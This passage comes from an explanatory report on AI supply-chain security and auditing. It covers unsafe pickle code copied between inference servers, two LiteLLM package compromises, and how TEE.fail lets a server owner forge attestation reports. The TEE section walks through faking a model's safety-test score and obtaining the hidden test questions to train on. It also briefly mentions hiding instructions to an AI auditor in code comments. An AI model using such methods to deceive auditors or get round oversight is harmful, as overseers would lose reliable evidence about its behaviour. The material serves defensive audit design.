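Each auditor starts with an SBOM. The first firm's SBOM lists SGLang and pyzmq, but not the file that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM. That file is now part of SGLang and has no package name or version of its own, so a generator that reads lock files doesn't record it.

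The CVE for the original file lists vLLM as the affected software, so the scanner doesn't match it to SGLang. The entry for pyzmq doesn't produce a match either, because the CVEs are for the projects that misuse that library. The first firm's scan therefore doesn't report the flaw.

The second firm's doesn't either, because the CVE for Max Server came out on November 18, 2025, about five months after the reported date of the fix. For the third firm, the result could depend on the database. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version of vLLM, while OSV's other entry, the maintainers' advisory, includes the 0.9 releases and lists 0.10.0 as the first fixed version. A scanner using the shorter range would report nothing for 0.9.2. This gap matters less than the other two because the affected engine is off by default in 0.9.2, but an auditor would want to know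 that the code is there and check the setting.

All three scans can therefore report no flaws. If the auditors had agreed to check only listed components against known flaws, this is a scope gap. If the server's own code was in scope, the auditors missed a flaw even though Python's documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data.

Copying also means that patching the original code doesn't fix the copies, so each copy has to be repaired separately. SGLang's copy still had only incomplete fixes in November 2025, six months after the flaw in vLLM became public.

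### Finding code that no list contains

An auditor who knows about the flaw in vLLM can compare the file containing it with the source code of other servers. Similarity tools do this by breaking code into short pieces, fingerprinting them and looking for matches. This should work well when developers have copied a file almost line for line, as Oligo Security found in some of these projects, but it becomes less reliable as they rename and rearrange the code. The auditor also needs a known flawed file, and has to check by hand whether each match still contains the flaw. LMDeploy's developers made the same mistake in code that handles connections differently, so a search for text from vLLM might miss it.

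Searching for the unsafe pattern works whether or not the code was copied. The auditor looks for every place where a server unpickles data and works out where the data come from. Reviewers can find flaws quickly this way. Antiproof and Orca Security independently found the same SGLang flaw and reported it within five weeks of each other. But the search creates a lot of work, because the auditor must check each of SGLang's 20 or more uses of pickle separately, and some receive data only from other parts of the same server.

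The exact search terms matter too. A search for `pickle.loads`, the function that does the unpickling, would miss LMDeploy's mistake, because LMDeploy called `recv_pyobj`, which does the unpickling inside pyzmq. It would also miss a third SGLang flaw from May 2026, which involved dill, a tool similar to pickle.

An auditor also can't assume that a project is safe because it has adopted a safer format. While SGLang's maintainers were not responding to reports, CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen drafted a temporary patch that tried to read each message as msgpack and fell back to pickle if that failed. Orca Security explains that an attacker's pickled message would fail to load as msgpack and then be passed to pickle. Cullen's draft still blocked remote attacks, but only because it also limited the socket to connections from the same machine.

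The easiest approach is to ask the developers where they got their code, and to read the comments and change history. In SGLang, a comment on the first line of the flawed file pointed to vLLM. The auditor could then have checked vLLM's advisories as well as SGLang's, and found the CVE that the scanner had failed to match. This works only if the developers kept a record and somebody had already found the flaw in the original. In December 2024, for example, an auditor who followed the comment to vLLM would have found no CVE for this flaw, because vLLM's wasn't published until May 2025. Developers who use AI tools may not know where their code came from. Oligo Security notes that tools like ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones.

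Because each kind of search can miss unsafe code, auditors should also check which machines can send messages to the server's internal sockets. A firewall that admits only the firm's own machines blocks most of these attacks from outside, even if nobody has found the unsafe code. It would not have been enough for LMDeploy, because an attacker could use an ordinary web request to make the server connect to a machine of the attacker's choice and fetch the malicious message from it. An auditor would also have to check outgoing connections and whether the server required a key for such requests, which LMDeploy did not do by default.

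## LiteLLM in 2026: an AI gateway compromised twice

The unsafe code in AI inference servers was a mistake, but attackers can also add harmful code to a shared package. In 2026 they did this twice to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. Each malicious release was available for less than three hours. At the time of the first, the company behind LiteLLM was telling customers that it was certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001.

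### Why a gateway holds so many keys

AI providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM lets a developer write every request in OpenAI's format and use it with more than 100 models. A firm can install LiteLLM as a package inside one application or run it as a gateway, a server that connects all its applications to outside models. The gateway also controls who may use which model and tracks the cost. The company behind LiteLLM publishes the code under the name BerriAI but also calls itself LiteLLM.

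To pass a request on, the gateway needs the firm's API key for that provider. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway can store such credentials, encrypted, in its own database. Anyone who steals them can use the AI services at the firm's expense without any further login, as the security company Check Point warns in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. The same server often also holds cloud logins and database passwords.

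*Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security firm Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. Some of the organizations that own these environments may not know they have it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools install it as a transitive dependency.

### March: a security scanner let the attackers in

The March attack began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, had disclosed an earlier attack on March 1 and replaced its passwords and keys. But it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. For a few days, the attackers could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones.

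On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also took over 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Developers who had chosen an older version of the add-on by its label could therefore get the malicious scanner too.

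LiteLLM's build process ran the Trivy scanner automatically. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script always installed the newest version of Trivy without comparing it with a known checksum, so it installed the malicious version without anyone choosing it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two more weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived tokens, which work like passwords for programs, for publishing new versions. Trivy could therefore read the publishing tokens even though it didn't need them.

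On March 24, the attackers used the stolen access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's build process. Both versions collected passwords and keys from the computer they ran on and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this when an application loaded the gateway, and 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

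Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that McMahon's computer ran out of memory and stopped responding shortly after Python started. Without that bug, the two versions might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

### How long, and how many victims

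Accounts of the exposure time differ by more than a factor of four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Wiz gives nearly three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25. LiteLLM's 40 minutes end at about 11:19, close to Wiz's end time, so the accounts disagree mainly about when the attack started.

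The number of downloads fits the longer estimates of how long the malicious versions were available better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions, and users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in two hours and 32 minutes. Over the longer period, about 46% of installations would have fetched a malicious version because users requested the newest one.

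The start time matters to users checking whether they were affected. LiteLLM's notice gives a window that opens at 10:39, so a firm that installed the package at 9:30 and checked only the time could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Checking which version it installed would be more reliable, and the notice includes scripts that do this, searching from 8:00.

Automated systems install the same package repeatedly, so the 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK, another security firm, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. Several reports, including Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, linked all of these exposures to the malicious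 LiteLLM releases.

Most of those organisations probably lost their data some other way. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of them were exposed before LiteLLM's 40-minute window opened, and that the window came at the end of a five-day collection run. The malicious version of Trivy came out on March 19, five days before the window on March 24. If only the remaining 5% lost data through LiteLLM, that is about 125 organisations. The real number could be higher, because anyone who installed a malicious version between about 9:00 and 10:39 would fall into the 95%.

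### Why the official container images escaped

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM builds its official image from a list that gives an exact version for each dependency, and the image does not rely on the LiteLLM package on PyPI. Customers who ran the official image therefore never received version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Firms that built their own image during the attack could have received one of them if their build instructions asked for LiteLLM without naming a version.

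Luck may also have played a part. The tokens the scanner could access included those for publishing container images, so the attackers could perhaps have replaced the official image as well. A fixed list of dependencies would not have protected customers who downloaded the replacement. In October, an attacker did publish malicious official images.

PyPI recommends lock files that record a fingerprint of each package as well as its version, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both March releases. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so firms need a way to let those through.

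### The scanner as the auditor's own dependency

TeamPCP seems to have targeted security tools deliberately, since it also attacked a scanner made by the firm Checkmarx. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, says in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that these tools tend to run where developers keep valuable credentials.

Auditors use the same tools. Suppose the contract firm's auditor had installed the newest Trivy just after the malicious version came out, and used it to check the firm's components. Trivy could have stolen every password on the auditor's computer, perhaps including logins for other clients' systems. The auditor would then have become a common cause of failure for firms that share no software.

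The scan would also be worthless as evidence. The malicious Trivy is known to steal credentials, not to falsify results, but an attacker who controls a scanner can make it omit any flaw. The auditor would have to repeat the scan with a clean copy and, if a report had already gone out, tell its readers. The first scan would still be compromised evidence even if the second gave the same result.

Scanning also counts in a firm's favour during an audit. An auditor who checked whether LiteLLM scanned its software for vulnerabilities would have found that it did. The auditor would have discovered the danger only by asking which version of the scanner ran, who could change it, and what else it could read.

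### October: a key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases for a week. According to its *v1.83.0*, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with separate environments and short-lived credentials, and had the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs look for signs of further tampering. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes more safeguards, including signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish a release.

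In October, an attacker got past all of them. LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, and early news reports repeated this. The final explanation, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), starts with a mistake made five months earlier.

On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental tool separate from the gateway. The platform ran AI agents that proposed changes to code on GitHub. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from public view and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it in October. Aqua made a similar mistake in March, when it left some old credentials working after it knew about a leak.

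On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform needed a token to propose changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. It gave the attacker control of every repository, and GitHub doesn't require a second login step for this type of token. The attacker then made LiteLLM's build system reveal other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

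LiteLLM publishes releases through a separate, more heavily protected repository. The attacker first tried to get a change approved there, failed, and then used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The change made the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository.

The release still needed approval, normally from the account tied to the office laptop. But LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could send customers bug fixes more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, so relaxing it probably only made the attack less conspicuous.

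The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on October 21, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The affected images included those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so a customer who had avoided the March attack by using the official image could have been a victim in October. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

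*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Wiz put downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, using data from ClickPy, a database of PyPI downloads. By then, users were downloading LiteLLM about 23 million times a week, or roughly 237,000 times in an hour and 44 minutes. So about a fifth of downloads were of the malicious version, compared with 46% in March. More users may have pinned LiteLLM to a specific version after the first attack, but the comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources and cover different times of day.

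Like version 1.82.8, the October release stole credentials whenever Python started. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could reach, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Criminals use such logins to run AI models at the victim's expense. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. Martin calls the October attacker unidentified, while Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP.

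### A valid signature on a malicious package

A signed build record could have exposed the March attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and those versions had no record from LiteLLM's own build process. LiteLLM later adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which helps users notice when a release didn't come through the project's usual process.

The October release did come through the usual process. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An auditor who checked the container image's signature and fingerprint could have found no problem with either.

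But the image's build record named the wrong source repository, Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that checks for the correct name would reject the image. Build records therefore protect a firm only if it decides in advance which source to accept, in addition to checking that the record is genuine.

Even that check worked only because the attacker used a separate repository. With the owner's token, the attacker could have put the malicious code into LiteLLM's own repository, and the build record would then have shown the correct source. But anyone reading the repository could have seen the code, which may be why the attacker avoided this.

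The public source code stayed clean in both attacks, so a reviewer could have read every line without finding a trace of either. Comparing the published package with the source would have worked better. After March, LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases, and all of them matched.

### The audit record beside the attacks

| Date in 2026 | Attacks and repairs | Audits and certificates |
|---|---|---|
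| March 19–20 | TeamPCP publishes the malicious Trivy | The compliance firm Delve denies issuing fake SOC 2 reports |
| March 24 | Malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Delve offers its customers free new audits |
| March 30 | LiteLLM announces a clean version, 1.83.0 | LiteLLM announces recertification with Vanta |
| May 27 | LiteLLM exposes the master key | |
| October 10 | The attacker uses the key | |
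| October 21 | Malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 | |
| No date given | | LiteLLM announces an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report |

In March, LiteLLM said on its website that it was certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and offered the reports to enterprise customers on request, according to TechInformed. A SOC 2 examination produces an auditor's opinion rather than a certificate, but companies often call it a certification. TechCrunch reported on March 26 that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification.

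Shortly before the attack, an anonymous Substack post had accused Delve of falsifying audit work. Delve replied on March 20 that it does not carry out audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It also denies faking evidence. On March 24, it offered its customers free new audits and security tests.

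If Delve's description is right, the soundness of LiteLLM's first SOC 2 report depends mainly on the auditor who signed it. Customers would need to know who the auditor was, whether they came from Delve's network, and how much of the evidence they checked directly. The AICPA expects auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. An auditor who relied heavily on evidence assembled by the company that brought them the work might not meet that standard. TechInformed's account doesn't establish whether any of this happened at LiteLLM.

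In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek both certifications again with Vanta, another compliance firm, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later confirmed that the SOC 2 report was ready, but did not name the auditor or the period covered. It is also undated, so it does not show whether customers had the new report before the October attack.

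### Unsound audits, or the wrong kind of check

One explanation for the March attack is that the first audits were unsound. The weaknesses in LiteLLM's build process were fairly ordinary. Every step of the build could read the publishing tokens, and an auditor could notice that without foreseeing an attack on Trivy. The auditor also had a reason to ask about outside tools, because one of the SOC 2 criteria, CC 9.2, covers how a firm manages its suppliers. If these weaknesses existed during the audited period and the build process was in scope, a careful auditor could have reported them.

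A careful auditor could also have followed the standard and still missed them. The SOC 2 criteria are general, and each firm designs its own controls to meet them. A control such as "we scan our software for vulnerabilities" doesn't require the firm to use a fixed version of the scanner. Trivy is also free software that LiteLLM could download without a contract, so it might not have appeared on a list of suppliers.

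The other explanation is that these audits don't test what a package contains on a given day. This is true of both standards, which concern a firm's controls and how it manages risk. No auditor could have examined version 1.82.7 before March 24, because it did not exist yet. The newest LiteLLM on PyPI was malicious for a total of four hours and 16 minutes, by PyPI's figure for March and Help Net Security's for October. An auditor who checked it at one random moment in 2026 would have had about one chance in 2,000 of catching either attack.

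The SOC 2 reports may also have excluded the free package, whose users were most at risk. LiteLLM offered the reports to enterprise customers, but most of the people who received the malicious versions used the free package. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's own cloud service, and the October attack did not affect the private registry for enterprise customers. If the reports covered only services like these, their conclusions could have remained accurate throughout both attacks. In that case, a developer who saw the certification on LiteLLM's website and then installed the package from PyPI would have been using software that the reports did not cover.

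So the second explanation is enough to account for the malicious packages, even if the first audits were excellent. Unsound audits could only help explain why the build process was weak enough for one compromised tool to lead to a malicious release. The two explanations are compatible, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The October attack makes it harder to blame only the first audits. By then LiteLLM had changed its compliance firm and rebuilt its release process. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report in *Security Update* that Veria Labs had also been auditing the gateway's code and that LiteLLM was paying outsiders to report flaws. None of this stopped an attacker from publishing another malicious version. Better audits alone would probably not have prevented the March attack either.

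However, the October attack does not show whether anyone falsified evidence for the first reports. It exploited different weaknesses, most of which arose after the first audits, and a company can suffer a second breach whether or not its earlier audits were honest. To find out, someone would have to compare the auditor's working papers with LiteLLM's records from the same period.

The October attack isn't a fair test of the new SOC 2 report either. If the report covered the weeks after May 27 and the Agent Platform was in scope, the auditor could have asked for proof that LiteLLM had revoked every exposed key. Overlooking the unrevoked master key would then count as a missed flaw. If the period ended before May 27, or the experimental platform was out of scope, the auditor couldn't have found the key. Nobody could have reported in advance that LiteLLM would relax its approval rule in the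 week of the attack.

For firms that use LiteLLM, both attacks also came as later changes. A firm can't expect its auditor to examine every new version of every package, but the auditor can test whether the firm pins package versions and waits a few days before installing new ones, because these habits leave records over a whole period. A three-day wait would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, as long as someone else discovered them in that time.

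## TEE.fail: when the hardware evidence for an audit can be forged

LiteLLM's October release had a valid signature because the attacker controlled the process that signed it. Some proposals for AI audits would have the processor sign the evidence, with a key meant to be hidden even from the machine's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC showed that an owner can extract such a key with equipment that costs less than $1,000. They named the attack TEE.fail.

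### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading it. A hospital could then process patient records on a rented server without trusting the company that runs the server. It would rely on the chip's manufacturer for security instead, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains.

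The hospital can't see what is running on a distant server, so it checks by remote attestation:

1. The processor loads the software into the TEE and computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
2. The hospital sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with an attestation key, which should never leave the chip.
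4. The hospital checks the signature, and checks that the manufacturer has certified the key and not revoked it.
5. The hospital compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the software it approved.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same kind of check for AI systems that help judge grant applications. If every step succeeds, the hospital has good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software, but not that the software works properly. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out the same limit for audits. When the software is secret, outsiders can confirm only that something with a certain fingerprint is running, as Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit*.

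### Running an audit inside a TEE

AI auditors like remote attestation because it could resolve a standoff with developers. A developer doesn't want to share its model's weights, and an auditor doesn't want to share the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Members of the public have to trust both and can't tell whether the model they use is the one that passed.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test inside a TEE. The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a report that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program. The report goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, another TEE checks the model's fingerprint against the log and attaches signed evidence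 to each answer.

The researchers tried this on Amazon's servers with a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but according to their price table, that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary server without a TEE. They expected GPUs with built-in TEEs to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

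Others have since extended the idea. Imamura would run security scanners on a firm's secret source code inside a TEE, then use a second certificate to show that the running program came from that code. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inspects the code. The audited firm could hide instructions to the auditor in a comment, and attestation would not detect this because it only confirms that the approved auditor ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and includes hardware attestation in the highest. It also mentions a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used TEEs on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, but only for small, non-production systems.

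### The weakness in the memory encryption

All these schemes depend on the attestation key staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues traced the weakness to the deterministic encryption that server processors use for memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result.

If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one memory address, someone watching the memory sees only two different encrypted values. After learning which value means "yes", the observer can read every later answer without breaking the cipher. The researchers used patterns like this to recover signing keys. As with EUCLEAK in smartcard chips, the mathematics was sound, but the hardware leaked the secret as it ran.

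Encryption that mixes in a fresh random value each time would hide the repetition. Intel's early TEEs for personal computers used this kind of encryption, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers need as much as a terabyte, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the same approach would seriously slow them down. Manufacturers have generally chosen speed over resistance to physical attack, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

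TEE.fail was the third attack of its kind within about a month:

| Attack | Type of memory | Technologies affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 |

WireTap also extracted attestation keys. Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, mainly lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail matters more for new audits because it works on DDR5, the memory that current servers use. Earlier research estimated that equipment for watching memory cost around $170,000, so the price has fallen by a factor of at least 170. All three attacks require physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control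 of the operating system, which a machine's owner normally has.

### What the researchers could forge

Each Intel machine has a key that Intel has certified. In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from fully updated machines. They could then use any computer to sign a report for any software, whether or not it had run in a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

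The NVIDIA result relied on a different weakness, which was that NVIDIA's reports were not tied to the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers could therefore present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran a language model chat application without any protection, and it passed the checks. A user who verified everything could still have been sending private messages to an unprotected machine.

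On AMD hardware, the researchers extracted a signing key from the OpenSSL library while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. This shows that AMD's TEE can leak secrets, including any key that an audit program uses to sign its results. Extracting such a key is a narrower result than forging AMD's own attestation reports.

### Which audit conclusions fall

Suppose a developer has to show that its model refuses at least 90 of an auditor's 100 dangerous requests. The test runs in a TEE on the developer's own Intel server, and the model refuses only 62. If the developer has extracted the server's key, it can sign a report with a score of 94. The signature is valid, and Intel has certified the key. The developer can copy the correct random number into the report, along with the correct measurement, because the fingerprint of the approved test program is public.

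Compromised evidence like this also hurts honest developers. A developer whose model really refused 94 requests can offer only a report that a dishonest competitor could have forged.

A forged report can also spoil later audits. In the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor encrypts the questions with a key that the TEE's attestation authenticates. If the attestation is false, the key can belong to the developer, who can read the questions and train the model on them. The model might then score 94 in a genuine TEE on an untampered machine. That report would be authentic, but the score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new requests. An auditor who suspects a forgery therefore needs new questions as well as a new report.

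The extent of the damage depends on whether one key has leaked or the design is at fault. Suppose a hundred audits each rely on reports from a different Intel server, and one server's key leaks. If each auditor accepts reports only from the server named in the audit plan, one audit loses its evidence. If the auditors accept reports from any genuine Intel chip, whoever has the leaked key can forge reports for all hundred audits until someone notices the leak and Intel revokes the key.

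Reports signed before the leak may still be trustworthy, but an auditor can't tell their age from the signature, because a forger can write any date. The auditor can use the public log to show that a report existed before a certain day, but must also establish when the key leaked. That may be impossible if the owner extracted it in private.

If the fault is in the design, the owner of any affected server could have extracted its key, and could extract a replacement key the same way. All hundred audits then lose the assurance that came from the hardware alone. The reports may still be true. Those from servers that no interested party could physically access are still credible, as are findings that never relied on the TEE, such as a review of who has access to the building. Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for evidence therefore needs a condition about who controls the machine.

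TEEs on servers mainly protect a customer's data from the cloud provider, which has little reason to attack its own business. In an AI audit, the server may belong to the developer, which has the most to gain from a false report. Even a developer that rents all its computing could buy one server to forge the evidence. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that attestation certifies which code is running but not where. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't distinguish a reputable data centre from "an attacker's basement".

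### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD do not intend their TEEs to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position on physical attacks and confirms that the research extends to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk. Intel assigned no CVE, so vulnerability scanners have no Intel entry to check for.

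This reply is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The biggest providers have armed guards and biometric locks, and an attack would probably need help from inside. But the protection depends heavily on keeping people out, since estimates of the time an attack takes range from three minutes to about 15.

The manufacturers' reply doesn't work for an audit on the developer's own server, because the attacker they exclude is the developer, whom the evidence is supposed to guard against. The chip's assurance doesn't cover that attacker, so an auditor who overlooks the exclusion and trusts the chip's signature is relying on evidence the developer could have forged.

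Auditors could easily have overlooked this exclusion. Goodin found that none of the three manufacturers stated it prominently, and NVIDIA had advertised protection against anyone with physical access to the servers. Four months before TEE.fail, Schnabl and colleagues also counted on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which TEE.fail did not target. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do, and its users have to trust Amazon. But because Amazon keeps the machines, tampering with a test there would be much harder for a developer than tampering with one on a server in its own building.

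### Proving where a machine is

Chuang and colleagues say that no software update can repair the encryption in current processors. Programmers can hide some patterns by adding changing values to the data before the processor encrypts it, but this protects only the software they rebuild. Intel told Goodin that a full solution would make servers significantly more expensive to run.

Most of the work since then has tried to establish who has custody of the machine. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a cloud provider signs a statement that it owns the machine with a given identifier. The machine's attestation report contains the same identifier, so an auditor can match the two. Another method, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds evidence from a separate security chip and checks the software that manages the virtual machines. It covers more than Intel's method but is harder to install.

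Both methods still rely on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest provider that removes a registered machine from its data centre. The machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the provider updated the list. An endorsement is also useless if the provider that signs it is the developer under audit.

The methods were only partly available in the first half of 2026, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel had published its specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft and Amazon already signed statements that a machine was theirs. Google did not do this for its ordinary protected virtual machines but was reportedly working on it. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sent people to check individual machines, which is slow but doesn't depend on the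 provider's signature. Blockchain networks that had admitted any machine with a valid attestation report now also restrict who may run the machines.

There is some progress on the NVIDIA weakness too. A 2026 draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a combined report for an Intel virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. The report is meant to show that the virtual machine and GPUs belong together, which should make it harder to borrow a GPU's report. It probably won't help against someone who can forge the Intel half.

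In October 2026, Imamura concluded that a neutral third party should host the TEE for an audit. The host should have no reason to forge the developer's results or steal its code. Large cloud providers are natural candidates, but Google also develops frontier models, so it would not be a neutral host for an audit of its own models. A harder problem is that governments might compel a provider to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that its highest level could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but neither country is likely to accept a host that the other can compel.

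Imamura's certificates also become invalid when the manufacturer revokes the hardware version that produced them. The auditor then has to repeat the work on a repaired platform. This rule is sensible for flaws the manufacturer can fix, but it doesn't help when the manufacturer considers the attack out of scope and revokes nothing.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the chip

Schnabl and colleagues suggested repeating an audit on TEEs from several vendors, so readers could choose which to trust. TEE.fail makes this less attractive because the Intel and AMD products share the same weakness, much as separately written programs often contain the same mistake. Each extra TEE also receives the model and the questions, so a leak from any of them exposes both. Repeating the audit still helps if different organisations keep the machines, because a forger would have to corrupt all of them to avoid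 mismatched results.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and it need not reveal the secret data. But larger computations take more work to prove, and Imamura considers the method impractical for heavy tasks such as fuzzing or an AI code review, which a TEE can run with only moderate overhead.

The highest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* combines attestation with unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, destructive tests on hardware samples, and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. The whistleblowers and the separate teams look most useful against TEE.fail, because an attacker can remove the equipment after extracting the key. An inspector who arrives a week later may find nothing, and taking the chip apart may not reveal anything either. The full combination was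 not feasible in January 2026, and the paper's tentative date for it was late 2027.

An auditor can check a model that is already on sale much more simply, by sending it test requests through an ordinary customer account. If the model really refuses 94% of dangerous requests, it will refuse at least 17 out of 20 new ones about 97% of the time. A model that refuses 62% will do so only about once in 40 attempts, so even a small sample would probably expose the forged score. The test can't prove that the model on sale is the exact one in the report, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that such tests cover only the threats their designers know about. It also doesn't work for unreleased models, which an auditor can reach only through the developer.

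## Project Glasswing: thousands of reported flaws awaiting a patch

Unlike the weakness behind TEE.fail, most software flaws get repaired, but for a time before the repair only a few people know about them, and most auditors do not. Project Glasswing put thousands of flaws in this position at once. Anthropic started the program in April 2026 so that it and about 50 partners could search important software for vulnerabilities with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview.

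### From private report to installed patch

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishing the details after an agreed time. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made file can take over any server that runs modelload, the package that nobody examined for the contract tool's audit.

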